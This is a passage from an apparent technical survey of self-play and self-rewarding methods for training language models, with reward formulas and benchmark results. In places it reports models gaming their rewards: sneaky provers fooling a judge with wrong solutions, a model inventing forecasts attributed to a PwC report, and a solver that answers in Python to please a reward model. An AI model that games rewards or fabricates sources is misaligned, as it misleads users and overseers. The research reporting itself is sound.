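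The tests contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so guessing would score 50 percent. On ProcessBench, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 76.8 percent in the first round of self-play and to 77.7 in the second. It rose from 71.0 to 75.8 on held-out PRM800K problems, and from 54.9 to 60.5 on DeltaBench, which contains much longer chains of reasoning than the critic had trained on. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.2, 71.4 and 50.9 on the three tests.

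After the first round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2 percent of the time, and a second round of training on those games lowered ProcessBench accuracy to 72.0. Chen, Zhang and colleagues raised it to 77.7 by having the new generator play the original critic instead, which it fooled 32.5 percent of the time. In chess, a copy of the player is automatically an opponent of the right strength. When the two roles require different skills, one player can become too strong for the other, and someone has to rebalance the game.

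### Provers that must convince a weaker judge

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when assessing these solutions as they did with less optimised ones.

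The game adds a second, much smaller model, which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. This model is called the "verifier", but it is a trained network that scores solutions, and so a learned judge. A prompt tells the prover either to be helpful and write a convincing correct solution, or to be sneaky and write a convincing wrong one. In the ideal outcome, which neural networks can only approximate, the helpful prover is always right, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions and rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

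Each round begins by training the judge to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data include solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, so tricks that fooled earlier judges become training examples. The prover then trains against the new judge. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the collection of solutions carries over.

Let V′ be the judge's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts in the same batch, itself included. A solution fits its role if it is correct and the prover was helpful, or wrong and the prover was sneaky. The prover's reward is

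- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role;
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not fit;
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

Suppose the helpful prover makes four attempts, which receive scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the first is wrong. The average is 0.5, so the first attempt earns −1.5 for being convincingly wrong, and the second earns 0.5. The other two earn −1 even though they are correct, because they were unconvincing. If the same four solutions came from the sneaky prover, the first would earn 1.5 and the second −0.5.

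Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. It gave the judge's score when the solution fitted the role and a fixed penalty otherwise. This reward was closer to their theory but worked less well, because the judge did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the judge tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

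With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find wrong solutions that convinced the judge. After the initial round, a judge with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack the researchers tried, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. The smaller judge in the main experiment was still vulnerable until the fourth round. A judge as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could anticipate its mistakes.

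The training also helped human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution and judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as training for correctness alone would have given it, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60 percent, against 80 percent with training for correctness alone.

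The tax may come from requiring the same text to both solve the problem and be easy to check. Kim and Lee first train a solver only to be correct, then train a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for a small judge while keeping the same answer. With Llama-2-7b-chat on grade-school problems, the solver reached 57.0 percent and the translator 56.9, while their version of the standard game reached 22.3. They acknowledge that their standard prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could account for part of the gap. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the translator may avoid the tax or may just produce text that suits the judge.

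### Is the criticism fair?

Zhao and colleagues are right that such methods have fixed functions. Designers decide that one model will imitate, another will find errors and a third will write checkable proofs, and self-play never adds a new role. The Absolute Zero Reasoner also has fixed roles, since it proposes and solves three kinds of programming task that its designers chose. The more important difference is that it writes its own problems, whereas SPC and the prover-verifier game both depend on a fixed supply of problems with known answers.

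A model trained for one fixed role can also help other models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had their critic check the work of three other models one step at a time. Whenever it found an error, the critic asked for a new attempt, up to five times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Model solving the problems | Alone | With the critic | Majority vote of five | Vote and critic |
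|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 78.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 94.0 |

The critic improved a model more than four times its size. By itself, it did about as well as taking the most common of five answers, with slightly better results for two of the models and slightly worse for Llama. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. The combination also beat voting with a scoring model trained on human step labels, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. On the harder AIME 2024 test, adding the critic to the vote raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 16.7 to 23.3 percent, which is only two more problems out of 30. The comparison doesn't include the critic from before self-play, so some of the improvement may come from the human labels it started with.

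SPIN is less open to the criticism that it relies on a hackable reward model. Zhao and colleagues describe SPIN as using the model itself as the reward model, and its score is indeed a ratio of the model's own probabilities. But SPIN does not use a model to judge answers, as Self-Rewarding Language Models does. The label on each pair records only which answer came from the dataset, so persuasive writing cannot change it. A judge model biased toward long answers keeps rewarding length indefinitely. If a SPIN model became too wordy, however, its answers in the next round would be longer than the dataset's examples, and training would push it back toward shorter ones.

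SPIN's instability is a separate problem, and an exact reward would not necessarily fix it. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming tasks with a reward from an automatic code grader. In a single 200-step run, the success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps and then fell almost to zero.

The main weakness of SPIN's reward is that it uses an answer's origin as a proxy for its quality. One prompt in the study asked how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compared with that of its neighbours. The example answer said that it had no access to the latest data and suggested official sources. After three rounds, the model had learned to open with a similar disclaimer, but it then gave precise growth forecasts for Horsham and the surrounding region. It attributed them to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC, though the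 loss does not check whether that report exists.

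## Letting a model judge the answers

SPIN's reward depends on where an answer came from, so it cannot distinguish a sound forecast for Horsham from an invented one. A model can instead read the answer and judge it. This is less exact, but there are good reasons to accept that.

Most useful tasks have no exact test. No program can decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether career advice suits the person who asked for it, so a developer who trains only on tasks with a verifier has to leave these out. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes them as tasks with no single correct answer, where the quality of an answer depends on what people prefer. The obvious substitute for a verifier is a model that judges the answers.

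Judging can also be easier than answering. Many people who could not write a good short story can tell which of two stories is better. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap, and its size depends on the task. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it, whereas testing a program is often much easier than writing one. Where the gap is large, a model's judgements can be better than its typical answers, and training on those judgements can improve the answers.

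Human feedback also limits how far a model can improve. Developers usually train a reward model on human preferences and then freeze it, so it cannot improve while the policy does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. They therefore have the policy judge its own answers, so that its answers and its judgments can improve together.

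Because training averages over thousands of comparisons, a judge that is usually right can still improve the policy, as long as its mistakes do not consistently favour the same kind of answer.

### One model that answers and grades

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B and examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations with human rankings. They used a set of 3,200 examples to teach the model to follow instructions and a set of 1,630 to teach it to grade answers. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written grades, so they had a model write the grades and kept those that put the answers in the same order as people had.

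Each round of self-rewarding then has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It grades every answer three times, and the researchers average the results.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better one.

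If the four averages are 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0, for instance, the model trains on only the first and last answers. The first round used 3,964 such pairs and the second used 6,942. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each model's answer better than one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the judging column shows how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

| Training | Win rate, percent | Judging accuracy, percent | Answer length, relative |
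|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples only | not given | 65.1 | not given |
| Instruction and grading examples | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1.0 |
| One round of self-rewarding | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1.4 |
| Two rounds | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2.3 |

The win rate doubled, and the model became a slightly better judge without seeing any more grading examples. This is the best evidence that answering and judging improve together. But most of the judge's improvement came from the human rankings, which raised its accuracy by 13.6 points, while self-rewarding added only 3.0.

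The growth in length is a reason for caution, because judges tend to favour long answers and GPT-4 may share that bias with the model it was scoring. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the later models by growing margins. This makes it less likely that the improvement appears only in GPT-4's scores, although the sample is small and people can favour length too.

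The method did little for reasoning. The model's score on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 over the two rounds. The researchers think self-rewarding mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that their seed prompts contained too little reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. It has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers.

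The safeguards are human-ranked grading examples and an outside judge, Claude 2. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest and earlier answers to 253 test prompts, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop training. They list reward hacking as an open question and do not claim that these safeguards prevent it.

### Should the judge keep learning?

A judge that shares the policy's weights changes whenever the policy does, and can get worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions, treating GPT-5's verdicts as correct. The model's own verdicts initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8 percent of the time, and three rounds of self-rewarding raised the quality of its answers from 89.9 to 92.2 percent. Deliberately flipping some of the model's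 verdicts lowered the initial agreement to 72.1 percent, and self-rewarding then reduced answer quality by 13.3 points.

Nearly all of that damage came after the first update. Quality then fell another 12.8 points when the model kept judging with its updated weights, but only 0.1 points when a frozen copy judged instead. Training on bad labels had made the judge worse, so it produced more of them.

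Chu and colleagues found an advantage in using a separate reward model as the judge and training it alongside the policy. A version with a frozen judge did about as well for three rounds, then levelled off. It ended 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. They attribute this to the policy reaching the limit of what the frozen judge could tell apart.

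The two results are compatible, because the judges learned from different labels. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the judge trained on its own verdicts. In *J-Zero*, the judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. For example, it learns to prefer the solver's answer to the challenger's, since only the solver has trained to answer. Continued training seems to help a judge when its labels don't come from its own verdicts.

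*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) presents theoretical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, but the reward in its training procedure is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer. The guarantees therefore do not directly apply when the reward is a written grade for usefulness or clarity.

### A creator that evolves the prompts

Yuan and colleagues generated prompts without considering which ones the model could learn most from. That choice is central to eva, which Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) present in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*. The solver writes several answers to each prompt, and a fixed reward model scores them. A proposer, here called the creator, then rates the prompt x by the gap between the best and worst scores:

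info(x) = max r(x, y) − min r(x, y)

The creator picks prompts with probability proportional to this gap and rewrites them into deeper or broader versions. The solver then trains on the new versions. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, while the answers to another score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The gaps between the highest and lowest scores are 0.6 and 0.1, so the creator is six times as likely to pick the first prompt.

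The gap estimates regret, which is how far the solver falls short of the best possible policy. Nobody knows the best possible answer, so the solver's own best attempt stands in for it. A proposer that only tries to make the solver fail can choose impossible prompts. The creator has little reason to do this, because the gap is small when every answer scores badly.

Ye and colleagues applied eva to gemma-2-9b-it, using 10,000 prompts from a mostly human-written set. They measured the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests.

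| Training | Arena-Hard win rate, percent |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.3 |
| DPO on the original prompts | 51.6 |
| Then prompts with large gaps, not rewritten | 55.3 |
| Then rewritten prompts, picked at random | 57.5 |
| Then rewritten prompts, picked by gap (eva) | 60.1 |
| Then new human prompts instead | 59.8 |

The rewritten prompts were about as useful as new human ones, even though they required no new human work. Rewriting random prompts produced 5.9 of the 8.5 points that eva added, so rewriting matters more than selecting prompts by score gap. Selection still matters, because favouring prompts with small gaps lowered the win rate to 52.3%.

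Longer answers may again explain part of the improvement. On AlpacaEval, another set of user requests, the win rate rose from 51.7 to 55.5, but the length-corrected win rate rose only from 55.0 to 55.4. Length cannot explain everything, because eva did better with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that scores fresh answers throughout training. With RLOO, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 54.2 to 61.0, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 52.6 to 62.4.

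Ye and colleagues treat eva's fixed reward model as an oracle, and eva relies on that model's quality for protection. They found larger gains with better reward models. They also warn that the creator may write prompts unlike those the reward model trained on, which would then need continual retraining of the reward model. The gap in scores could also be misleading on such prompts, since a judge that scores erratically gives equally good answers very different scores.

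### Language Self-Play and its quality score

eva starts with human prompts, while the method in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* starts with none. One model writes N questions as the challenger and G answers to each as the solver, and a reward model gives each answer a score R. With V(q) for the average score of the answers to question q, and V̄ for the average over all questions, the training signals are

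solver: R(q, a) − V(q)  and  challenger: V̄ − V(q)

If the answers to one question average 0.8 and the answers to another average 0.4, then V̄ is 0.6. The challenger becomes less likely to ask the first kind of question and more likely to ask the second. A KL penalty discourages the challenger from drifting into meaningless strings of words.

In some runs the game still degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python, even when code was no help. Their remedy is a second score. A frozen copy of the starting model gives each exchange up to seven points: two for a clear task and a well-written instruction, and five for an answer that is understandable, relevant, complete, well organised and likely to please the user. With R_Q for this score and V_Q for its average over the answers to a question, the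 rewards become

solver: R + R_Q  and  challenger: −V + V_Q

A nonsensical question may still lower V, but the challenger now loses quality points for asking it. The challenger does best when it makes a clear request and the solver earns good quality points but a poor score from the reward model. After 1,000 iterations, the challenger was asking for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

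The solver's answer about the submarine is well organised and suitably cautious, but it gives the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the true figure is about 11. None of the seven criteria covers factual accuracy.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval. As a baseline, they trained the same model by reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions that an OpenAI model had generated. They count ties separately, so the original model wins only about a third of the time against itself.

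| Training | Win rate, percent |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Alpaca | 40.9 |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1 |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6 |
| Alpaca, then self-play without the quality score | 40.0 |
| Alpaca, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1 |

Self-play without data did about as well as training on Alpaca. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so differences of about a point mean little. The quality score made a noticeable difference only in the second stage. In that stage, the win rate on a conversational subset rose from 28.7 to 46.3 percent, but the model got worse on a subset of typical chatbot requests. The researchers attribute this decline to the challenger's orderly style of question.

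*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* reports that, with the quality score in place, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely". With the reward model that had encouraged Python, rising rewards did not lead to better AlpacaEval results, so the researchers switched to a more reliable one. They accept that the judge's quality limits what the method can achieve. A later version of the paper adds tests in mathematics and coding.

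### Counting votes instead of grading

An agreement reward is useful because it requires neither the right answer nor a judgment of quality. The model attempts a question several times, and a short program takes the most common final answer as the label. Attempts that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. This works only for answers short enough to compare, such as numbers, so it cannot score letters or advice.

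A vote among a model's attempts can pick the right answer even when most of the attempts are wrong. If three attempts out of ten are right and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins with three votes against one for each of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 attempts raised the score of PaLM-540B, a Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Training on the vote is meant to make a single answer as good as the vote.

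Majority voting fails when many of the model's attempts make the same mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training on a mistake that wins the vote makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. It also shows that false majorities become much more frequent on harder questions. In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model answered 0 to unrelated science questions and received full reward because all its attempts agreed.

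### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, combine voting with a proposer, so that training needs neither questions nor answers from people. Two copies of a base model become a challenger and a solver and then train separately. Each round has three stages:

1. The challenger writes mathematics questions and trains for five steps on a reward for difficulty, while the solver stays fixed.
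2. The challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver attempts each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. A filter keeps the question only if three to seven attempts agree with the label.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

With p for the share of attempts that agree with the vote, the challenger's reward for a question is

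1 − 2|p − 0.5|

For ten attempts, this gives the following values.

| Attempts that agree | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The challenger's reward is therefore highest for questions on which half of the solver's answers agree. The reward is zero for questions the solver always answers the same way, and 0.2 for questions that produce ten different answers.

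The argument for aiming at a success probability of one half is that it guarantees the solver the most room for improvement. The KL divergence between the solver and the best policy it could reach is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the probability of success and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The numerator is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9.

But that argument is about the true solve rate, and R-Zero measures only how often the attempts agree. Suppose five attempts give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and two give other answers. The challenger earns the full reward, the question passes the filter, and training makes the right answer less likely.

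Two more rules lower the challenger's reward. A question in the wrong format gets 0. The system also groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for each question in it. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies, the reward for each drops by 0.25, so a question that would have gotten 0.8 gets 0.55.

The table gives the average over seven mathematics benchmarks, with the Absolute Zero Reasoner for comparison.

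| Model | Start | Untrained challenger | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 36.6 |

R-Zero scores higher than Absolute Zero on every model, although it trains models on mathematics while Absolute Zero trains them on programming. On three tests of general reasoning, R-Zero raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 26.3 to 31.2 and the larger one's from 32.0 to 34.5. The paper's abstract gives the smaller model's gains as 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning, but the detailed results give 7.4 and 4.8. When Chu and colleagues reran R-Zero, the two Qwen models gained 4.1 and 5.8 points in mathematics, and performance peaked in the second round.

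The most favourable result for R-Zero is perhaps a comparison with human data. Huang and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model on mathematics problems with human labels, and it averaged 50.5 over the same seven benchmarks, only 0.6 points above R-Zero's average. Running R-Zero before training on the human labels raised the average by 2.35 points over training on the labels alone.

The filter is R-Zero's main safeguard. Huang and colleagues reason that very low agreement often means an ambiguous question or an unreliable label. Without the filter, the smaller model's general-reasoning average fell from 31.2 to 26.7. Its drawback is that it also discards questions with eight or more matching answers, where the vote is most likely to be right.

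Keeping the two roles in separate models also helps. When one model played both, performance peaked after the first round, and the labels were less accurate from the start. In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of real instructions instead of none, and filter the generated ones for quality, diversity and difficulty. They report that training on votes matched training on high-quality data with verifiable rewards.

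### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

Huang and colleagues checked their own labels, with unflattering results. They treated GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions per round as correct, and ran a separate check with Gemini. The table shows both checks for Qwen3-4B-Base, along with the mathematics scores from the run that Gemini checked.

| Round | Labels correct according to GPT-4o, percent | Labels correct according to Gemini, percent | Mathematics score |
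|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| 4 | not given | 42.2 | 46.5 |

The two checks give different levels but show the same trend. The main cause seems to be that the challenger learns to write harder questions, as intended. The solver from the first round answered 59 percent of first-round questions correctly, but only 47 percent of those from the third. *AERO* (2026) reports the same pattern for another system that generates its own questions, where the accuracy of majority votes fell to 35 percent by the fifth round. By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes training on a given pool of unlabelled questions, where label accuracy rose from round to round. Voting is much safer when training does not push the questions towards the limit of what the model can do.

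The solver improved for three rounds even though the labels got worse, partly because the vote remained more accurate than a single attempt. On third-round questions, the vote was right 63 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, while no version of the solver exceeded 50.5 percent.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of labels have a component in common. If wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and the correct labels determine how the model changes. This is the best recent argument for agreement rewards, because it explains how a label can be wrong for one question without ruining the training as a whole. The argument is weaker when a model has a systematic misconception, because many wrong labels can then push the weights the same way and do not cancel.

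Label accuracy does not fully explain the eventual decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate after the first round, when 70.6 percent of its labels were still correct, while a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until its label accuracy had fallen to 48.8 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes it less varied and amplifies its biases.

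Later methods try to identify doubtful votes. R-Zero treats a 5–4–1 split the same as a split of five votes against five single answers, because both give p = 0.5, although the winning answer is much less certain in the first. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) presents a system that also filters questions by the ratio of votes between the two most common answers. Such filters can remove questions with close votes, but not questions where a wrong answer wins by a wide margin. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, consensus gives no independent guarantee of correctness.

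### How much comes from learning the format?

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea. Their proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes one question at a time. The solver makes four attempts and earns 1 for an answer that agrees with the majority vote. The proposer earns 1 unless all four answers are the same or all four differ. For programming, where testing is easier than solving, the proposer writes unit tests, which the system runs instead of counting votes.

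Their most useful contribution is a control, a solver trained with rewards only for correct formatting. The control is needed because a model can score higher just by learning to put its answer where the grading program checks. The figures are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Multiplication, percent | Linear equations, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 |
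| Format reward | 82.6 | 55.3 |
| Agreement reward | 94.8 | 60.0 |

Formatting accounts for less than a quarter of the gain in multiplication but about 70 percent of the gain in linear equations. The model clearly learns more than formatting from the agreement reward, but comparing it only with the untrained model would have greatly exaggerated how much algebra it learned.

The proposer's preference for questions of medium difficulty is the only real safeguard. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues say that nothing checks whether the questions are reasonable, and that a model which keeps agreeing on a wrong answer has no way to correct itself. They suggest adding some labelled data. One of their examples shows how such an error could begin. The proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. The solver rounded the quotient down from 3.69 to 3 and answered 235. If most attempts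 did the same, the reward would teach the model to keep rounding down.

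## Letting a program run decide: the Absolute Zero Reasoner

Running that calculation in Python would reveal the rounding error, even if every attempt by the solver shared it. Zhao and colleagues built the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) around this kind of check. A single language model invents small programming puzzles and solves them. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, determines which puzzles are valid and which answers are right.

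The "zero" in the name means that this stage of training uses no human-written problems, answers or worked solutions. Zhao and colleagues started from models that had already been trained on large amounts of human text and code.

### One program, three kinds of task

Every task starts from a program p, an input i and the output o that the program returns for that input. The solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. Take this program:

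```python
def f(numbers):
    odd = [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1]
    return sum(odd) * len(numbers)
```

It adds up the odd numbers in a list and multiplies the total by the length of the list. For the input [1, 2, 5], the odd numbers add up to 6 and the list has three entries, so the output is 18.

In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output, 18. The proposer writes only the program and the input, and the interpreter computes the output, so the proposer doesn't need to be able to work out the answer itself.

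In abduction, the solver gets the program and the output 18 and looks for an input that produces it. The list [9, 2] works as well as the proposer's [1, 2, 5], so the solver doesn't have to match the proposer's input. The system runs the program on the solver's input and accepts it if the program returns 18.

In induction, the solver writes the program. The proposer takes an existing program, writes ten inputs for it and adds a short message about what it does. The interpreter computes the ten outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, and its program must also give the right outputs for the other five.

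The hidden pairs help detect wrong programs that fit all the visible ones. Suppose the visible inputs are [1], [2], [5], [1, 3] and [3, 3, 3], with outputs 1, 0, 5, 8 and 27. A program that multiplies the sum of the odd entries by the number of odd entries, instead of by the length of the list, fits all five. But it returns 7 for the hidden input [7, 2], where the right output is 14. Infinitely many programs fit any handful of examples, which is why Zhao and colleagues also let the proposer send a message.

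Every valid task has at least one known solution: the computed output, the proposer's own input or the original program. Alice's tasks in the early work on asymmetric self-play had the same guarantee.

### From a single seed to a growing collection

AZR stores past tasks in a separate buffer for each of the three types. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one program, the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. They say the model could have started without it. Before training begins, the model writes programs and inputs, using earlier ones as examples, until each buffer holds four batches of 64 tasks.

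Each training step then goes as follows:

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six past tasks, picked at random, and writes a program and an input that should differ from them. For induction, it gets one past program and writes inputs and a message.
2. The interpreter tests the proposals. Valid ones go into the buffer, whether or not they earn the proposer a reward.
3. The solver attempts a batch of each type. If there are too few new tasks, older ones from the buffer make up the number.
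4. An optimiser updates the model on its work in both roles.

Zhao and colleagues also tried filling the initial buffer with problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended lower, so starting from the model's own simple programs apparently did not hurt the final results.

### What makes a task valid

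A proposed program must run on its input without an error and return something, use none of 15 listed Python modules and functions, and give the same output when the interpreter runs it again.

Some entries on the list, such as `subprocess`, could let a program interfere with the computer it runs on. Others, such as `random` and `datetime`, could make its output depend on chance or the clock, leaving the task with no single right answer. Running the program twice catches many of the remaining cases but not all. If an output depended on a fair coin toss, the two runs would still agree half the time. Zhao and colleagues used only two runs to save computing power. For safer execution, they recommend a separate service built for running untrusted code.

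These checks establish that a puzzle has a definite answer. Whether it is a useful puzzle is left to the proposer's reward.

### The rewards

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that fails the validity checks counts as badly formatted.

To score a valid proposal, the system has the model attempt it eight times. With s for the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

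- 0 if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − s otherwise.

| Successes in 8 attempts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver completes in only one of eight attempts, although they write that tasks of moderate difficulty receive the most reward.

Chance brings the formula closer to the description. A very hard task will often produce eight failures, and then it earns nothing. If the solver's true probability of success is p, the proposer's average reward is

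(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

Here 1 − p is the average of 1 − s. The formula subtracts (1 − p)⁸, the probability that all eight attempts fail, because the proposer then earns 0 instead of 1. The average reward is 0.29 when p is 0.05 and 0.50 when p is 0.5, and it peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26. The proposer therefore earns the most on average from tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, which are harder than the tasks R-Zero targets, with a success rate of one half.

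With two roles and three types of task, there are six combinations. AZR compares each reward r only with others from the same combination, much as SPIRAL does for its games and players:

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward for that role and task type in the current batch, σ is the standard deviation, and A is how much training strengthens or weakens the answer. Suppose the solver gets 80 percent of deduction tasks right but only 20 percent of induction tasks, and all its failures earn −0.5. The average rewards are 0.7 and −0.2, and σ is 0.6 in both cases. A correct answer then counts for 0.5 in deduction and 2 in induction. With one average for both types, every correct answer would count for 1, and the model would get less credit for its rare successes at induction.

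Zhao and colleagues used no KL penalty.

### Results in 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which uses AZR's puzzle format. They averaged the scores within each group, then averaged the two results. The table compares AZR with models trained in other ways. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on 57,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, CodeR1 on 12,000 coding problems, and AceCoder on 22,000 coding problems.

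| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | AZR | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | AceCoder (rule-based reward) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
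| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CodeR1 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

The Coder version of AZR had the highest overall average in the comparison, 1.8 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero. It also had the highest coding average, by 0.3 points. Several models trained on mathematics did better than it in mathematics, and the best of them averaged 45.8.

These figures are from the preprint. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Zhao and colleagues repeat the claim of the best overall performance but give no numbers. They also specify that AZR uses no external data from people or from distillation (training on another model's output).

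AZR's lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero depends on the starting model. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on human-written problems, starting from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. When AZR started from the same model, it scored 46.8, which is 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero.

Even so, 46.8 is impressive for a model trained only on its own puzzles. It matches the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the Qwen developers trained from the same base model on about a million worked examples and 150,000 reinforcement learning examples.

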